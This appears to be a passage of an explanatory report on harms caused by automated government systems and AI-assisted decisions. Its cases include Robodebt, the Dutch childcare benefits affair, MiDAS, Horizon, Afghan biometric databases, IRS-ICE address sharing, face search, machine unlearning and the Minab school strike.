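Robodebt's fault showed up in its pilot, unlike the faults described in the previous section. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme repeated the pilot's results, 60% of its interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia extracts). Managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved, and they went ahead with the scheme.

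By early 2017 the criticism was public. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry, but the Department of Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice. In an April report, the Ombudsman asked for clearer letters and a reassessment of debts, but the scheme continued.

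Appeals did not stop income averaging either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an appeals tribunal rejected the method in numerous cases. The department could cancel those debts and keep using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions so that other claimants could learn of them.

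Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Royal Commission found that some deaths may have led the department to review the individual case, but none led to a proper review of the scheme. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department, denied before a Senate committee that the scheme had caused suicides. Even when it is uncertain whether the scheme caused a death, correcting only that person's file cannot prevent someone else from receiving the same notice.

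### What Australia paid back

The Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission's figures differ slightly. Most refunds arrived in late 2020, a year after the court orders, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

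The first class-action settlement added about A$112 million, which victims received in September 2022. The agency calculated these payments roughly as the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The payments therefore compensated people for losing the use of their money, but not for illness, a broken marriage or a lost home.

*‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (The New Daily, 2021) reported that when Justice Bernard Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence of dishonesty, and the victims' lawyers appealed in 2024. They obtained another A$475 million, more than four times the first payment. The lack of this evidence in 2021 had probably reduced what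 victims could get then.

The Federal Court approved the new robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money. That averages A$3,800 each. Late registration closed in May 2026, so eligible people who missed the notice will get nothing from this settlement.

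Compensation can affect a person's benefits. Under the ordinary rules, the government could have taxed the new Robodebt payments or counted them as income. So it promised new laws to exempt them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Claimants on benefits must still report changes in their bank balances.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports total redress of about A$2.4 billion, most of it cancelled or refunded debts. Felicity Button, a victim, told reporters that people had lost relatives, divorced and gone bankrupt, and that money could never make up for the damage to their mental health.

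The officials responsible have faced limited sanctions. A public-service investigation found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct 97 times, the welfare charity ACOSS reported. Campbell and another former agency head, Renée Leon, committed 25 of the breaches, but the investigators could not punish them because both had left the service. Ten unnamed officials committed the other 72, according to Information Age's *Failure of government*. Some of the ten were fined or demoted, but none lost their jobs.

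In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* found that two of the six people referred to the Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted because, according to the *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, their most important admissions came during the investigation and criminal courts cannot use them.

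### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim part of the cost of childcare back from the tax office. Between 2005 and 2019 the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud or demanded far more money than their mistakes justified. Politicians had called for stricter checks, especially after journalists revealed in 2013 that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants claim benefits and leave the country.

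From 2013 the tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the scores came without explanations. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

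Many families came under suspicion in other ways. A special team investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their clients as a group. It often assumed, without statistical evidence, that 80% of those clients were fraudulent. In 2014 the office classed 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although a judge had found no fraud there in 2012 and later visits to childminders had found none either. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality. It remains unclear how many victims the risk model selected and how many came from group investigations or routine checks.

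The recovery rule then turned small errors into large debts. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her share of the childcare bill, the office could reclaim the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and fallen €200 short on her share might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the office could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

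A label in a parent's file could make such a debt permanent. Normally, debtors paid what they could for two years, and the office then stopped trying to collect the rest. Parents labelled as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" could not use this arrangement. A 2016 memorandum recommended applying the label automatically to anyone with a childcare-benefit debt above €3,000, though it is unclear whether officials followed it.

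Suspicions also spread through a separate fraud register that held the names of about 270,000 people. The tax office shared some of its entries with other public bodies before closing the register in 2020. Deleting an entry could not reverse a decision that one of those bodies had already made because of that entry.

Dutch authorities placed more than 2,000 children of parents affected by the benefits affair in care between 2015 and 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. Whether the affair caused those placements is disputed. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made child-protection measures more common overall. That average does not rule out that debt pushed some families into crisis. Cancelling a family's debt also doesn't automatically return a child who has spent years with foster parents, because the family court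 must decide what is best for the child now.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in August 2017. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned colleagues that the office was acting unlawfully. The case drew wider public attention only in September 2018. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, shortly after promising victims at least €30,000 each.

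In early counts, about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The government first set aside about €500 million, but official cost estimates later passed €5 billion and kept rising. The recovery operation was still handling claims in 2026. Money alone could not speed up the work, because caseworkers had to reconstruct years of letters, payments and losses for each family, often from incomplete files.

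### Automatic fraud findings and trusted computers

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to check unemployment benefit claims for fraud. It applied fixed rules and didn't use machine learning. When a claimant's statements differed from an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefit back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a US$2,000 discrepancy became a US$10,000 debt.

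About 40,000 people received fraud findings before Michigan stopped making them automatically in August 2015. A later state review of some 22,000 findings that the MiDAS software had made alone reversed 93% of them. Michigan repaid about US$21 million, but some people had already gone bankrupt. A court approved a further US$20 million settlement in 2024. MiDAS findings involved an accusation of dishonesty as well as a claim of overpayment, whereas Robodebt cases usually involved only the claim of overpayment. An employer who had garnished a person's wages would not learn from the refund alone that the accusation was false.

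In 1999, the state-owned British Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software that used no machine learning. When Horizon wrongly showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office required the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the shortfall. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

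A change in the law made those prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed a computer worked unless there was evidence otherwise. To prove a suspected software error, a subpostmaster needed technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

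The Post Office convictions stood even after the High Court found serious bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software in December 2019, because a civil judgment does not overturn a criminal conviction. That took criminal appeals, in which courts quashed the first six convictions in December 2020 and another 39 in April 2021. Parliament annulled hundreds at once in 2024, but some of the convicted had died by then.

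### Detection lag and remedy lag

In the table, a harm counts as recognised when clear evidence of it reached people with the power to stop it, even if they did nothing. This definition matters most for Robodebt. If recognition instead meant the government's admission in November 2019, the detection lag would grow from about eighteen months to more than four years. The remedy lag would shrink by the same amount, so the victims' total wait would not change.

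| Case | First harm counted | Detection lag | Remedy lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mid-2015 | About 1½ years, to early 2017 | Nearly 4 years to most refunds; nearly 10 to the first payments for wider harm |
| Dutch childcare benefits | April 2014, when the tax office accused the Eindhoven parents | Just over 3 years, to August 2017 | More than 2 years to the first compensation; unfinished after 9 |
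| MiDAS | October 2013 | Nearly 2 years, to August 2015 | About 2 years to most refunds; more than 8 to the damages settlement |
| Horizon | About 2000 | About 13 years, to 2013, when the Post Office's own lawyers warned that its expert witness was unreliable | About 11 years to the mass annulment of convictions; payments continued in 2026 |

The dates are approximate, and some insiders in the Dutch and Horizon cases had evidence earlier. If the Dutch affair were counted from 2005, when the first wrongly accused parents received demands, its detection lag would rise to about twelve years.

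In three of the four cases, full redress took far longer than recognition. This may be partly because a program can issue thousands of decisions by applying one rule, but the losses differ from person to person, so somebody has to assess them individually. In Australia, for example, claimants could accept a fixed sum soon or wait until 2028 or later for an assessment of their own losses.

### What carries over to machine learning

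Three of these systems did not learn from data, but they still show what can happen after a system flags someone. A debt collector handles a debt the same way whether a neural network or simple division produced it, and a missed letter does the same damage. These three cases are not evidence of how often machine-learning models err.

A learned model can make the flag itself harder to contest. A Robodebt victim who found her payslips could show with a calculator that the debt was wrong. A Dutch parent with a high risk score could not have done the same, because even the official reading the score did not know what had produced it. But the Dutch score did not create a debt by itself, and an official who checked the application fairly could have stopped the process there.

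Two American arrests in 2025 show how an error can spread from software that does use machine learning. In April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure in February. Facial-recognition software had returned his photograph as a possible match, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, but Williams is 6 feet 2, and his phone records placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July. Williams had been applying to become a jail officer, and he said the application stalled after his arrest.

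Once the victim had mistakenly picked Williams's face from the line-up, the police had eyewitness testimony that would have remained even if they had discarded the software's false match. But her identification was not independent evidence, because software that searches for similar faces tends to find innocent people who look like the offender.

The other case is the arrest of Angela Lipps, who says she lost her home while in custody. Both cases concern policing. There is less public evidence that machine learning in benefits offices has caused the whole chain of harm. Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot before the model was in regular use.

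### Did law and policy cause the harm?

Some of these facts suggest that software was a minor cause. Australian officials had used averaging before Robodebt, though only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. In the Netherlands, officials and judges created the all-or-nothing rule, and a parent selected by a human investigator owed as much as one selected by the model. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would have found families with small paperwork mistakes, and the tax office would then have ruined them. The Australian Public Service Commission called Robodebt a failure of government "in both policy design and implementation".

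Automation greatly increased the number of people harmed. Australian staff had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system could issue up to 20,000 notices a week. At the old pace, staff would have needed more than forty years to process the first 866,857 possible overpayments. The government's expected savings depended on removing most of the staff, who were the people most likely to notice that a debt made no sense. The policy would have been unlawful even if staff had carried it out by hand, but it would have reached far fewer people before the courts intervened.

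Sun summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Human review might have prevented many Robodebt debts, but the Dutch tax office had people involved throughout, and British prosecutors reviewed the subpostmasters' cases before courts convicted them. These people were following a harsh rule or trusting a computer record, and adding more people would not have changed either. The software determined how many people were exposed to each error, but how badly it harmed them depended largely on law and policy.

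## Why can collected data and surveillance systems not be recalled?

The Dutch tax office closed its fraud register in 2020, but by then it had shared some entries with other public bodies. An agency that deletes its own records often does not know how many copies exist elsewhere. Ordinary databases carry this risk too, but AI adds to it by making old data easier to search and combine.

### Three reasons information persists

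Collected data is hard to recall because nobody can reliably count the copies. Unlike removing a paper file, copying a database leaves the original in place and unchanged. Access logs may list official exports, but not the spreadsheet an employee later made from one, or a photograph of the screen. Agencies also routinely share records. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine about how files kept by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, can feed into border screening. If ICE corrects a mistake in its own file, border officers may keep using the old version unless the correction reaches them.

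Some data also describes things a person cannot change, such as fingerprints, which cannot be replaced after a theft the way a bank card number can. In 2015 the US government's personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. Engineers can limit the damage by storing a scrambled version of a print and changing the scrambling after a theft, but this does not help once someone has the original image.

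Third, software improves while the data sits in storage. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best face-search program failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Someone who agreed to a photograph in 2014 could judge the risk only by what software could do at the time. In ten years, software may be able to identify several people in a street-camera image that is too blurred to use today.

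### The Afghan databases

When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they captured equipment that American forces had used to register Afghans. The Intercept (2021) reported that the equipment included devices called HIIDE, citing a US special-operations official and three former military personnel. Soldiers use a HIIDE to scan a person's irises, fingerprints and face and check them against military databases and watchlists, as The Conversation's *The Taliban reportedly have control of US biometric devices* explains.

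The HIIDE devices held only part of the data. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) cites two members of the US military who said each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. The central US database held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch examined that database and five Afghan systems, most of them ordinary identity or payroll databases.

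| System | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| US military database (ABIS) | Biometrics of detainees, suspected threats and Afghans who worked on US-funded projects | Reported capture of HIIDE devices that stored some of the profiles |
| National identity cards (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, relatives, religion, ethnicity, occupation | Under Taliban control, according to Human Rights Watch, which documented no particular search |
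| Army and police biometrics (AABIS) | Irises, fingerprints and photographs of soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police pay (APPS) | Home addresses, relatives, character witnesses and, from 2021, biometrics | Accounts conflict; staff reportedly lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the US had removed the servers |
| Intelligence service pay | Similar details about intelligence staff | An unnamed former official said the Taliban seized equipment; unverified |
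| Supreme Court pay | Judges' biometrics, relatives, addresses and cars | Judges believed the Taliban were using it; unverified |

The best-documented search is that of a former military commander, who told Human Rights Watch that Taliban forces held him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his irises with a HIIDE, a device he recognised from his own training. They said they would kill him if they could confirm that he had been in the military, but they found no match and released him. His account is evidence that the Taliban tried to use the equipment, but it does not show which data they had. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* makes the same distinction.

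The evidence for other claims is weaker. One judge said that Taliban members went to her mother's home, an address that she believed only the Supreme Court's system held. Other judges passed on a report from a Telegram group that fingerprints had exposed a colleague who was renewing his passport. Local journalists reported as early as 2016 that Taliban fighters were scanning bus passengers and executing members of the security forces, but Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that the source of the fighters' data is unclear. A widely repeated suggestion that the Taliban printed lists of former soldiers from the databases was one anonymous person's guess, which FindBiometrics quotes from MIT Technology Review.

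Human Rights Watch documented reprisals in which the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021. It did not trace any of these cases to a biometric search, and the Taliban could also have found people through neighbours, paper files or captured colleagues. It would be hard to prove whether they used biometric searches, since the Taliban did not answer questions about which systems they could use.

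Some Afghans had protected themselves by hiding their professions, which they could do only before the data changed hands. Five of the judges had not given their profession when they applied for identity cards, and a former deputy commander had registered as a farmer. Human Rights Watch later asked the US government, the European Union, the World Bank and several companies what they had done to warn people of breaches. Only one company replied, and it did not allow its answer to be published.

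### Tax records in immigration enforcement

In Afghanistan an enemy captured the data, but function creep can also happen when one agency agrees to give its records to another. In 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to supply ICE with taxpayers' addresses. Congress made tax records confidential after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, with narrow exceptions. One exception allows the IRS to help with a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the reply may go only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

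ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS compared ICE's file with its own records automatically, without machine learning. If a name and tax number matched, the IRS released the address without checking it against the one ICE had supplied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number where the postcode would go, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses using this or a second matching method, all to a single ICE employee.

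In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to block the agreement, finding that the law probably allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a proper request. On 8 September, however, the court upheld an order against the matching procedure the IRS had used to carry out the agreement. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reported. The government had argued that the order hindered law enforcement.

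In February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts issued a separate order forbidding ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from viewing, copying or acting on the addresses they already have. The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 October, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). These rulings are all preliminary, so the final outcome is undecided.

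FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reported that the September judgment described unlawful disclosures as "difficult or impossible to remedy" once made. ICE's requests went through from July 2025, and the first order stopping them came in November. A ban on using the addresses cannot undo an arrest an officer made in those months, and it may not cover an address that someone has already copied into another list.

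Old records can also keep people under suspicion after their circumstances change. ICE officers in Oregon used an app called Elite to map people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reported court testimony that these could include immigrants who had since become citizens, and that the app's leads were generally "not accurate". Other attempts to link data have failed in court. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reported that in October 2026 a federal judge struck down a Justice Department policy of checking states' voter rolls against immigration databases.

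### False matches in a face search

ICE officers carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that the US border agency adapted the app from technology used at ports of entry. It also reports that at first only Border Patrol agents near the southern border used the app. ICE has since used it on streets far from any border.

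The rules for face scans at the ports were not applied when the technology was used elsewhere. American citizens can decline the face scan for travellers, and if they agree to it, the government keeps their photographs only until it has verified their identity. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*, Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS keeps data from the Mobile Fortify app for up to 15 years, whatever a person's age or citizenship. They also say that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times.

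Enlarging the database makes more innocent people turn up in each search. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with one for every stored face, and reports a match when the two are similar enough. The *false match rate* is the chance that it wrongly matches photographs of two different people. If the rate is *f* and the database holds *N* other people's faces, a search produces *f* × *N* false matches on average. With a rate of one in a million and ten million faces:

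0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10

| Faces in the database | False matches per search at 1 in a million | False matches per search at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 million | 200 | 2 |

The last row matches the size of Mobile Fortify's database, which holds about 200 million photographs according to the news outlet 404 Media, cited in tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*. DHS replies that the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases. A higher threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more of the people it should find. To average one false match in every ten searches of 200 million faces, the false match rate would have to be one in two billion comparisons.

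Even a strict setting can leave many errors. Suppose officers scan 100 people, half of whom are in a database of ten million, and the software finds 95% of those. If one comparison in 100 million gives a false match, they get about 47 correct matches and 10 false ones, so roughly one match in six is wrong. Real errors also cluster, because false matches are more common among relatives and people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. In one raid that 404 Media reported, the app gave two different names for a detained woman, both wrong.

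Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the app speeds up arrests and leads ICE to detain fewer people with legal status. This may be true, since a correct match can quickly clear someone whom officers would otherwise have held. Testing the claim would require counting wrong matches as well as correct ones. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that scrutiny of the technology often overlooks its unequal effects on different racial groups.

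### What deletion can achieve

Deletion works best before an agency has shared the data. If the agency also clears its backups, little risk remains. Deleting a person's face from a search database stops later searches from returning her, even if engineers trained the matching software on her photograph, because the software only turns faces into numbers and the names are stored in the database.

A trained model can keep traces of its training data after the data is deleted. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit the examples, and deleting the examples does not change the weights. A regulator can therefore order the deletion of the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' photographs.

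*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data without discarding the whole model. The dependable way is to retrain without the data, which can be very expensive for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining. They divided the training data among several smaller models and combined the models' answers by vote, so deleting a record requires retraining only the model trained on it. With 20 equal groups of data, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining, but 20 deletions, one in each group, take as much work as retraining everything.

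Approximate methods adjust the weights of the finished model instead, and they often hide information rather than remove it. Deeb and Roger tested several such methods on language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues merely stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The share of "forgotten" knowledge that the models could still produce rose from 21% to 83% on average.

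Both experiments suggest that an agency should not accept a model's failure to repeat a record as proof that the record is gone from the model. The experiments used text models, so the percentages do not carry over to face recognition or welfare software.

### The case for keeping data

Old data can do a lot of good, sometimes because newer methods extract more from it. New York's medical examiner is still identifying victims of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center by applying better DNA tests to stored remains, and announced three more identifications in August 2025. DNA tests on old evidence have also cleared hundreds of wrongly convicted Americans. In 2018, California police solved a series of murders from the 1970s and 1980s by comparing stored crime-scene DNA with profiles on a family-history website. Most people had joined the site to trace relatives, so the case was also an example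 of function creep.

Deleting data can harm the people it describes. In 2010 the British Home Office destroyed thousands of landing cards recording Caribbean migrants' arrival decades earlier. It later demanded that long-settled residents prove their right to live in Britain, and wrongly detained or deported some of them. Former staff said they had used the cards to confirm when people arrived, though the government replied that the cards could not have proved continuous residence. Refusing to collect data can also harm people. From December 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security generally stopped taking fingerprints from detained immigrants applying for legal status, but officials could still reject applicants for missing their fingerprint appointments. A judge blocked the policy in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *US court blocks Trump govt’s policy restricting detained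 immigrants*.

A record that exposes a person to further harm can therefore also be her best evidence of the harm already done. In the tax case, the IRS used ICE's request file to estimate that under 5% of its disclosures, or fewer than about 2,400 people, involved incomplete addresses. If both agencies had deleted everything when the lawsuits began, the people whose addresses the IRS wrongly released might never have been able to prove it.

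The Massachusetts judge's order avoids that loss because it bars ICE from acting on the addresses but leaves them in existence as evidence. However, it protects people only if ICE obeys it, and the appeal court could still lift it.

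## How do errors in AI-assisted targeting become irreversible?

A missile strike on the wrong target can't be undone, whereas a judge can still forbid ICE to act on an address that the tax office should not have released. Armed forces therefore run several checks to catch targeting errors before firing. AI can help with these checks, but it also lets planners prepare many more attacks in the same time, which leaves less time to check each one.

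### The targeting process

Planners choose *deliberate* targets in advance. These are usually fixed sites, such as a barracks. *Dynamic* targets, such as a moving vehicle, appear during an operation, and crews may have only minutes to decide. The table shows the usual stages for a deliberate target. The stages' names and order vary between armed forces, and crews rush or skip some stages for dynamic targets.

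| Stage | What people do | Where AI may enter | How someone could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | Analysts record what a site is and who uses it | Sorting images and messages, spotting changes | Compare the record with recent images, maps and public websites |
| Nomination | Planners propose the site for attack | Suggesting and ranking targets | Ask how old the evidence is |
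| Vetting | Intelligence staff check the evidence | Flagging old or inconsistent records | Go back to the original sources |
| Legal review | Lawyers check that the target is military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive | Summarising evidence, drafting justifications | Demand missing evidence, consult the list of protected sites |
| Approval | A commander decides | Comparing weapons and timings | Refuse or postpone |
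| Strike | A crew fires | Guiding the weapon, recognising the target | Abort, or divert a missile that allows it |
| Damage assessment | Analysts judge what the weapon hit and whom it killed | Comparing images from before and after | Too late for the dead, but it can prevent a second strike |

Before a strike, an error can easily be corrected if an analyst changes an entry or a commander crosses a site off the list. But the later stages of targeting depend heavily on the first. A lawyer who reads that a building is a barracks will ask how many civilians live nearby, but probably won't check whether it is a barracks.

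The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one screen, and Military Times reports that it also classifies targets and recommends weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise objects in drone video. Palantir built Anthropic's language model, Claude, into the system, but accounts differ on what it does. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it summarises documents. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, though "supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target.

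### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Much of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The school also had a separate entrance, a playground and its own website, but American records still listed the site as military.

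An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

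Negotiations with Iran collapsed early in 2026, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. According to the New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the school as a target. They remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of strikes.

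Maven made this pace possible. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News. Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence.

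Two other checks might have caught the mistake. Centcom had a team to map where civilians were and suggest ways to attack that would endanger them less, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. American doctrine also provides for vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Centcom vetted this target.

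Satellite images had shown changes at the school's site for nearly a decade before the strike, and an analyst had noticed them at least six years before it. During that time, correcting one database entry would have removed the school from the target list. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, but finding out that quickly did not help anyone in the building.

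There is no final count of the dead. The differences between the published figures are modest:

- Early press reports, repeated in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, gave more than 175 pupils and staff.
- Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.
- Minab's prosecutor announced 156 in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.
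- Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

An Iranian vice-president said in November that some of the surviving children had lost limbs or suffered extensive burns (quoted in Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*).

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby base. The mission also found that American forces had been reckless rather than merely negligent, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said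 that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs somewhat from the account of Bloomberg's sources, who described an old classification that reviewers sincerely believed. The difference matters legally because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

The mission's findings are not binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them. The Trump administration had at first suggested that Iranian forces hit the school. In May, Centcom's commander said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces, and in June President Trump said that nobody had hit the school on purpose.

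The Pentagon had apparently still not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike by early December 2026. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold back the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, though the House bill would require its release only to a committee. Until the investigators' evidence is public, outsiders cannot check how much the reliance on Maven contributed.

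### Bad data or too much trust in software?

Albergotti's article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Former military officials told him that people were to blame, because analysts had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. He argues that AI was unlikely to make this error and might have prevented it, since even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. He adds that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a human-made list for years.

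Palantir also denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

Both arguments are compatible with the inquiry's reported findings. People maintained the record that contained the error, and some of them then trusted Maven to find errors that Palantir says were not its responsibility, so staff may have relied on a check that nobody was performing. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could have caught the mistake, but nobody has published how many errors the function misses or how many false alarms it raises.

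Faster software does not replace the people who do targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had withered as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### What haste does to review

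Suppose planners draw up a list of 1,000 targets and 1% of the entries are wrong. Ten of the targets are then civilian sites. If review catches 90% of the errors, one wrong strike goes ahead:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 1

If haste cuts the share caught to 50%, five go ahead:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 5

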